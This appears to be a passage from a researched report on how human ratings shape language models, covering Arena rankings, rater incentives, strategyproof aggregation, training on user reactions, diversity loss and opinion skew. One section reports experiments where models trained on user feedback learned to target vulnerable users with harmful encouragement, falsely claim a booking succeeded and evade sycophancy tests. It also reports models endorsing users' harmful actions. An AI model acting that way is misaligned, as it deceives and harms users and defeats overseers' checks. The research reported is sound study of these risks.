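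where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature across all votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, but always writes the longer answer. If longer answers win 55% of votes between equally good models, the adjustment cuts A's lead to 36 points.

The ranking changed once LMSYS adjusted for length and layout. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, in the newsletter Interconnects, also noted GPT-4o-mini's frequent lists and line breaks, but gave another reason for Claude's position, that it refused too many requests. A refusal is a difference in substance, at least for a user who wanted the answer, and the adjustment is not designed to remove it.

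Style control can also remove too much. If better models tend to explain more, part of the effect attributed to length is really the value of the explanation. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Arena warns that a positive tone may naturally go with better answers. Rewritten pairs avoid this problem because they hold the content roughly constant, but they are artificial. The votes come from real use, which makes it harder to tell what caused them.

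In April 2025, Meta showed how a developer can tune a model for the ranking. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, its new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users who had found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on the site was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one Meta had released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The operators published more than 2,000 of the customised version's contests and added the released version to the site.

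Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site in the month before the launch. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits because some variants score well by luck and others really appeal more to voters.

The size of the first effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so a gap of 17 is not surprising. But if those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that such numbers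 depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

New votes correct for luck but not for the second effect, because a variant that appeals more to voters will keep winning. LMArena counts this as real improvement, and The Decoder reports that its operators called helping models suit the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what the voters are responding to. Singh and colleagues found that when data from the site made up 70% of a model's further training, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This suggests that a model can learn what does well on the site without becoming much better elsewhere. But LMArena objects that the test has only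 500 fixed questions and uses an AI grader, so it does not show how human voters would have responded.

Both the critics and the site's operators have an interest in the dispute. Many of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began their study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. The operators depend on the ranking's reputation.

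The rules have since become stricter. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, but if they release one, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer who lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The Arena dataset includes the text ranking both with and without style control.

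The votes now also affect which answers people receive. Arena's Max program draws on more than five million votes to choose a model for each request. In May 2026, Arena extended Max to images, search and coding, and made it the default for people who chat on the site.

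## Whether raters' pay, instructions and motives distort the ratings

Arena's voters are volunteers, so they earn nothing by choosing one answer over another. Developers also train on ratings they pay for, and those contracts can reward raters for working quickly, agreeing with other raters or following a guideline. Users who react to an answer are unpaid, but they judge it by how they feel at that moment.

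### Who the paid raters are

Large developers often hire raters through other companies. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that one of these, Mercor, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's contractors include GlobalLogic. An organiser who worked with GlobalLogic's raters told The Nation (2025) that Google may rely on up to 12,000 AI workers across all its contractors.

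Raters' pay varies widely. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, simple tasks pay $12–25 an hour and work for licensed doctors, lawyers and financial experts pays $75–200, though some workers describe earning as little as €3. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's US raters earn $16–21 an hour. GlobalLogic's first "super raters", who included writers and teachers, earned $28–32, and Outlook Business reports allegations that the company has been replacing them with lower-paid workers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South spent about a third of their hours on unpaid tasks.

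It isn't always clear whether companies train models on these people's ratings. In 2025 a Guardian article, reprinted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), described GlobalLogic's raters as making Google's AI "seem smart". Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If a company uses such measurements to decide which version to release, the ratings still affect what users receive.

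### Whose opinion a rating records

In a 2026 Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a contractor called Katya describes two projects she worked on for Mercor. On the first, several hundred people wrote possible user questions, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for an ideal answer. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and cancelled the project within days of her starting. On the second, she scored real users' conversations with a chatbot on set criteria, such as whether it followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

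Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) calls such lists of criteria "rubrics" and compares writing them to designing the bar exam. 凤凰网 explains that developers turned to rubrics because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable.

A rater who applies a rubric is mostly reporting someone else's opinion. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", because the rater extends the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne distinguishes this role from two others, in which raters provide evidence or have authority, and argues that developers should design the whole process around the role they intend raters to play.

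A detailed rulebook helps if the developer wants raters to extend its own judgment, since a rater who departs from the rulebook has made a mistake. But it makes the ratings poor evidence of what the public likes. Suppose 70% of raters would choose a friendly answer over a plain one, but the guideline tells them to mark down chattiness, so 90% choose the plain one. The reward model then learns a strong preference for plain answers, but that preference came from whoever wrote the guideline. This may protect users from flattery, but the developer can no longer claim that the wisdom of many judges supports the result.

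### What pay and quality checks reward

Paying raters per item rewards speed. Suppose a careful comparison takes three times as long as a hasty one and is right 80% of the time instead of 60%. A hasty rater then earns three times as much per hour. In the time it takes to collect 11 careful votes on a question, the developer could collect 33 hasty ones, but the majority would be right about 88% of the time instead of 99%. The real loss is probably larger, because hurried raters tend to rely on the same cues, such as length or a confident tone, so their errors don't cancel out.

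Hourly pay removes this incentive unless the developer also limits the time for each task. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. One of Google's raters told the Guardian that she felt pressure to work faster while editing material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google's raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer, according to documents Bloomberg had seen in 2023. Bloomberg also found, as quoted by OSNews, that they judged answers on subjects such as drug doses and state laws without any special expertise.

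These may not be isolated cases. Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. The union has an interest in reporting bad conditions, and the survey measured workers' opinions, not their error rates.

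Some platforms also penalize fast work. Asian Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* describes a trainer who had two minutes for each task and was suspended for a week after finishing in just under one. A rater who sees the right answer at once would then do better to wait, even though waiting doesn't improve the rating.

Developers can check raters' choices by hiding test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports a trial with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each judged nine pairs of answers, two of which were test questions, and would earn a bonus if they got both right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven. Such a check works well when one answer is clearly better, but on matters of taste it rewards raters for agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

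*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that comparing raters with experts is an inefficient way to identify careless raters, because careful people also disagree with each other. It proposes showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they repeat their choices. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 65% of the time and with their own earlier choice 80% of the time, while a careless one guesses. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other, the developer needs about 115 comparisons with the expert but only about 25 repeated pairs.

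The advantage depends on careful raters being that consistent, but the ten people who repeated their judgements after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. A rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on a consistency check.

Checking raters against their colleagues rewards them for guessing what the majority will choose. Suppose a rater prefers B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A, and earns a bonus for matching a colleague picked at random. The rater can expect to earn the bonus 70% of the time by choosing A, but only 30% of the time by choosing B. If everyone reasons this way, a 70–30 split in preferences becomes a unanimous vote for A before the developer fits a reward model, and the developer can't tell from the data that a minority preferred B.

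*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to better payment rules, which can reward honest opinions even when nobody knows the right answer. One of them, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. A rater with a minority opinion can then be paid well for reporting it, if others have underestimated how common it is.

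Raters can also save time by having a language model do the work. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing it. Her statement doesn't establish how common the practice is. The developer then pays human wages for AI ratings, which are biased towards long and agreeable answers, and doesn't know which ratings to discount. Comparing raters with their colleagues might even favour those who use AI if many of them use similar models, because AI graders agree with one another more often than people do.

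### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who cares how the model turns out also has reason to misreport their ratings to pull the average towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. The developer works out how much each rater values each answer and trains the model to give the answer with the highest average value.

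| Answer | Value to the rater who wants detail | Value to the rater who wants warmth | True average | Average after the first rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Detailed but cold | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins. But the first rater can vote against warm answers, pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. The balanced answer then seems worth nothing to them, and the cold answer wins. The rater who lied gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5.

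One dishonest rater can do far more damage in a large group. If everyone else has only mild preferences, a rater who falsely claims the strongest preference the method allows can outweigh them all and leave the group with almost no benefit.

A method is strategy-proof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. A simple one is random dictatorship, which chooses one rater at random and gives everyone that rater's favourite answer. It is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Raters have no reason to lie because their opinion counts only if they are chosen, and then an honest report gets them their favourite answer.

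Making a method strategy-proof, so that raters cannot gain by lying, can greatly reduce the average benefit. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the rest, but they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing the shared answer gives an average benefit of 0.99, while random dictatorship, which follows one rater picked at random, gives about 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof method avoids such losses. With $k$ raters, any such method achieves, in its worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that when three or more options can win, the only non-random voting rule under which no voter can gain by lying is to let one fixed voter decide.

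They therefore propose a method that makes lying nearly, but not completely, useless. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as warmth, and uses the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the rater with a weight of 3 pretends it is 30, the average rises from 0.8 to 6.2 but the median stays at 1. Because the developer can only estimate the weights from ratings, the method also plans for the worst case within the margin of error. Each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples, the most a rater can gain by lying falls by half.

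This guarantee assumes that training can adjust every feature separately, so that adding warmth never reduces detail. Real answers often involve trade-offs between features. A larger panel also needs more data from each rater, because one part of the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of raters. When the panel doubles, each rater must supply four times as many comparisons to hold that part steady.

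A median also ignores people who have good reason to feel strongly. The proof assumes the median is close to the average in a large panel, which is false when opinions are lopsided. If a tenth of raters badly need information about the Pell Grant and the rest don't care, the median weight on that information is zero, however many raters take part.

An and Du warn that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. Paid raters like Katya, who don't know which company they work for, have little opportunity to rate strategically and little to gain from it. Haste and guessing what the checker wants seem to be more serious problems with paid ratings. Users know which product they are rating, so an organised group of them would be better placed to influence how it behaves.

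### Training on hearts

Meta has tested training a model on users' immediate reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid raters who follow researchers' guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

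They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with one for helpfulness and one for safety. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model then each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
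| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Answers from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions. Goodbyes also became more common, because people tend to give a heart as they end a conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version repeatedly output "bye".

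The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices, so its fall shows that the hearts users gave and the paid raters' judgements favoured different answers. It does not establish that the answers were 16% less useful to the people who received them.

Like Plato's keeper of the beast, the reward model for hearts was good at predicting what pleased its audience. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with how often real users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Han and colleagues accept that on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

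*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting users' choices by how far each user can be trusted, judged using known gaps in performance between models. This should reduce the effect of random clicking, but it would not correct for a sincere taste for flattery that careful users share. It could also give less weight to people whose needs differ from those reflected in the developer's measure of performance.

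### When only a few users reward bad answers

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but some gave high ratings to encouragement instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly.

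Collecting ratings from more users would not have protected this group, because a model that can tell users apart raises its total reward by giving each group the answers that group rates highly. The 98% would outvote the 2% if the model had to treat everyone alike. These users were harmed by answers they rated highly, which is a different problem from the one that worries social choice theorists, that a minority will not get the answers it prefers.

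The researchers had trouble detecting and preventing this. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. In another setting, the assistant learned to claim that a ticket booking had succeeded when it had failed out of the user's sight. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

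These experiments show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. The simulated users were designed to be easy to tell apart, and the models were small and dated from 2024. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem matters even if only a few real users have bad rating habits. In Meta's test with real people, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may be especially vulnerable. But Han and colleagues compared types of conversation, not types of user, so their results don't show whether targeting occurred.

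One advantage of paid raters is that a model usually has no information about the one who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves and reveal something about who they are. Replacing paid raters with users gives the developer judges who know what they want, but it also gives the model information it can use to exploit them.

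### Diodotus on rewarding popular advice

In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, an Athenian named Diodotus makes an argument about how rewards affect advisers. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, but reopened the debate the next day. Cleon defended the sentence and suggested that anyone who spoke against it was showing off or had taken a bribe.

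Diodotus, who narrowly won the vote, replied that a sensible city would not give extra honours to advisers who persuade it, or punish or disgrace those who fail. Otherwise, he said, successful speakers would say things they didn't believe to win more honours, and unsuccessful ones would try to please the crowd in the same way. He added that in a city as suspicious as Athens, even a person with good advice had to lie to be believed.

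Preference training does what Diodotus warned against, since it makes winning answers more likely and losing answers less likely. A developer can't avoid this, because a model learns nothing from ratings that have no effect on it. But the developer can follow Diodotus's advice with raters by paying them the same whether or not they agree with their colleagues. Careless raters would also get paid, so the developer still needs to check raters' work. Hidden questions with clear factual answers seem the safest check, because no one fails them for having unusual taste.

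Diodotus also complained that Athens held advisers responsible for their advice but not listeners for accepting it. He thought people would judge more carefully if they shared the consequences. A paid rater who approves the wrong drug dose won't have to take it. A user might, but usually gives a heart reaction before finding out whether the answer was right. Developers could ask users to rate advice again once they know how it turned out. Han and colleagues suggest training on other signals, such as trust or whether people keep using the chatbot, but people may keep returning to one that flatters them.

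## Whether averaged taste narrows what models say and whose views they voice

Training on averaged ratings may narrow what a model says even when the ratings are honest and careful. The model may repeat the same few jokes, or always give one side's opinion on gun control. These complaints often come up together, but they are separate problems, because a model can lose variety without taking a side, as when it always tells the same harmless joke, and it can express one party's views in many different wordings.

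### Fewer different answers

In theory, training on ratings reduces variety whenever raters lean towards one kind of answer, as when a 70% preference for praising a cover letter became near-uniform praise. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. One version was trained only to imitate written summaries, and another also went through RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

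The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much closer to one another in wording and meaning. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model used one style for every post. But GPT-4 rated the RLHF version's summaries as better, even for news articles, which that version had not been trained on.

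Two further results suggest that the ratings were not the only cause. First, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each post from the imitation model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the imitation model's ordinary summaries, or more so, which means the taste captured in the reward model did not produce the house style by itself. Second, the researchers strengthened the penalty for moving away from the imitation model. In theory this should eventually restore that model's variety, but summaries of the same post became even more alike. The training algorithm probably had an effect that the formula for its ideal end point does not describe.

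In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures do not suit long answers.

### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put more of the blame on the ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to read. The researchers infer that raters favour typical text even when it is no better, which they call "typicality bias". They take the probability that the base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is. In their account, the reward is

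$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and α is the weight raters give to typicality. Training multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and the typicality term turns into an extra power of that same probability:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta\, r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

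Suppose a question has three equally good one-word answers, which the base policy gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 5, the exponent is 3.85. The trained model then gives them 85.5%, 12% and 2.5% of the time. The first answer gains because it is more familiar, although no rater thought the rarer answers were worse in any way that matters.

The value 0.57 comes from a public dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time. At β = 5, a model that initially gave the more typical answer in such a pair half the time would give it about 85% of the time.

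The measured weight does not fit the formula for longer answers, however, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues measured the average over its tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 3.85. The 59% figure doesn't depend on this, but some of the apparent bias may be good judgement. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing is probably also more typical.

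The researchers also checked four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time. They did not match the paired answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

If typicality bias is real, the raters share it, so averaging does not cause it, and even a perfect reward model would reproduce the bias.

### How much of the loss comes from ratings

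Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages of training by asking versions of one open model, Tülu-3, to continue poems. On their scale, 100% means the continuations have nothing in common. The base model scored 45.4%. After training to imitate written answers, the model scored 20.8%, and after preference training with DPO, it scored 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but the larger drop in points came before any training on preferences.

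Other studies reach different conclusions about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, the answers to a given question all meant the same thing for 40–79% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This may not be a problem, since a good model should give the true answer every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. According to *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, imitation and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, which may explain why studies with different measures disagree.

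Much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking for five answers at once, each with its probability, instead of one. After DPO, poems requested this way had about two thirds of the base model's variety, compared with less than a quarter for poems requested in the ordinary way. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the ordinary request produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The new request produced stories about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a disc jockey who collapses in mid-song.

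People also judged the results, rating pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for several at once, which any user could do without mentioning probabilities. Including probabilities in the request mattered more for poems and stories. The larger models of 2025 gained more variety than the smaller ones, which sometimes wrote worse given the more complicated request.

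*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling did not restore enough variety in book reviews. But *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM*, which gives examples from the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, also describes models as retaining unconventional knowledge that the usual way of generating text hides.

As recently as 2026, *Sampling More, Getting Less* called limited variety a central failure of modern language models and pointed out that different models also resemble one another. Companies presumably use different raters, so the resemblance more likely comes from something they share, such as similar training text or a common human taste for the familiar.

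Less variety is sometimes an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that a narrower range of programs can mean more efficient ones. For stories and ideas, though, less variety harms readers as a group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. A rater comparing two jokes can't detect this kind of harm, even with expertise and unlimited time, because the comparison doesn't show how many other people have heard the same joke.

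### Whose survey answers models matched

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that the two match exactly, and the score is lower the further the model's answers are from the group's on the scale of options. If 70% of a group answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% scores 1, and one that gives it 99% scores 0.71.

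The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which had also gone through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

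The later model, text-davinci-003, matched all these groups less well, but the match fell least for liberals and people with high incomes. The match fell partly because the model's answers varied less. On most questions, it gave a single option a probability above 99%, while people in real groups nearly always disagree. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to a caricature of liberals. When they exaggerated each group's answers so that its most common opinion dominated, the model's answers on contentious topics came close to those of liberals and moderates.

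The choice of raters is a likely reason that models voice some groups' views more than others. OpenAI's tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the raters who trained InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had college degrees. But they also note that OpenAI has not said who rated answers for its commercial models. Every model, including those never trained on ratings, matched people over 65 poorly. And a tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, behaved much like the untuned ones.

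At β = 5, a 60–40 split among raters leads the model to take the majority's side 88% of the time, as with the misconception that 60% of raters held. The result is the same whether the panel is biased and the public evenly divided, or the panel perfectly mirrors a public split 60–40. A representative panel would prevent a skew towards the wrong group, but strong optimisation would still make the model's opinions less varied than the public's.

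The instructions given to raters could also have caused the skew, since raters who follow a guideline pass on its author's views. The survey scores cannot separate this effect from that of the raters' own politics. The scores also come from models several generations old that answered with a single letter, and a model may express different opinions in conversation.

### What raters agree on

To separate these causes, researchers need to know who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones. Each person first described their background and values, then rated answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, which rules out guidelines as a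 cause of skew.

Before the conversations, participants from many backgrounds scored from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in a model. They largely agreed on the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89. Scores for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and spread widely in both directions.

What people said they wanted also only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations or the design of the task may explain this. Still, training on people's stated principles might produce a different assistant than training on their ratings.

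PRISM's sample is much broader than InstructGPT's group of about forty contractors, but its participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Preferences that the options leave out

A representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious rater picks the best secular answer, and the reward model gets no data showing that they wanted a religious one.

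The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. For everyday requests such as travel tips, people chose among a standard answer from a Llama model and three answers the researchers had selected, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced between them. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

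In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle of both scales, but many fell clearly into each of the four corners. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

These scores are rough. Each person saw 20 requests, of which only about 14 concerned these values, perhaps seven for each scale. Someone who chose at random would also average near the middle, so the cluster there doesn't prove that most people like balanced answers. A GPT-4o grader placed the models' answers on the scales, and it was right on 80–91% of test cases.

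The study tested only finished models, so it does not show when in training the skew arose. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers. These differences suggest that the text a model learned from in each language also matters, since a developer's worldwide guidelines alone would probably not produce them.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether training could teach models the missing preferences. Answers are usually collected by sampling each one independently, and a set of four collected this way included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Several training methods, including DPO, failed to teach models the full range of values from such data, even from the PRISM conversations, whose answers came from 21 models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers at once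 that "represent diverse values", the sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time, and the same training methods worked much better.

This problem arises when ratings are collected, and no method of combining them can recover a preference that people had no way to express. Meta's researchers used their new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of about 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see where people disagree before averaging the ratings.

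### A common answer or a personal one

If developers made a model's opinions as varied as the public's, fewer users might get the reply they want. Suppose 60% of grieving users want a secular reply and 40% a religious one. If the model gives each kind in those proportions without knowing who is asking, a user gets the reply they want with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Always giving the secular reply would suit 60% of them. A random draw would be even odder on a political question, because luck would determine whether a user heard the case for or against gun control. Santurkar and colleagues themselves say that matching public opinion exactly may not be desirable.

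Giving every user the same moderate answer has advantages. The answer can describe several positions, so a user with a minority view still finds that view there and also learns what others think. Outsiders can inspect and criticise it more easily because everyone gets the same one. Like the hedged answer that won the Borda count, it is also acceptable to many people.

But someone has to decide where the middle is. An answer about family duties that seems balanced in France may seem radical in parts of India. A reply to the grieving user that falls halfway between religious and secular comfort may console nobody. On a factual question, a compromise between a true answer and a popular false one is wrong.

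A personalised model could give each grieving user the reply they want, including the 40% who want a different reply from the majority. PRISM links ratings to individual profiles partly so that such models can be trained. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it for experiments on personalised models because few other datasets record the information those experiments need.

Knowing which group a user belongs to may not be enough for a model to reflect that user's views. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Jewish people. Most models then matched the group's opinions somewhat better, but the gaps between groups remained. Many people also differ from their group. For example, a religious person may not want a chatbot to talk about God when they are grieving.

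The greater danger comes when personalisation works, as it would for the applicant who likes hearing that their cover letter is ready. Ratings look the same whether a user likes religious comfort or likes to hear that vaccines are dangerous. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adapt to groups could also deepen polarisation.

In PRISM's survey, people largely agreed that accuracy matters but disagreed about values, so a developer could compromise by holding every user's answers to the same factual standard and letting only tone and values vary. Facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because many political disputes are partly about facts, and a model can mislead through what it emphasises. It would help to let users state what they want instead of inferring it from their clicks. Users who have asked for religious comfort know why the answer mentions God and can ask for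 something else. If the model has adapted to them without their knowledge, they may think that everyone gets the same reply.

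## Whether pleasing raters amounts to persuading the public

Preference training aims only to produce replies that people like, which is different from producing replies that they believe or that change their minds. A grieving user may like a reply without coming to believe anything new. A job applicant may enjoy hearing that a cover letter is ready but suspect that the assistant is only being polite. If the applicant believes the praise, it changes their mind only if they had doubts about the letter. A doctor with bad news can change a patient's mind without pleasing the patient.

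Experiments on language models have usually measured only one or two of these effects at a time.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about how people treat each other. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. Among replies that took a clear position, they counted how many endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The harmful actions tested included faking a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

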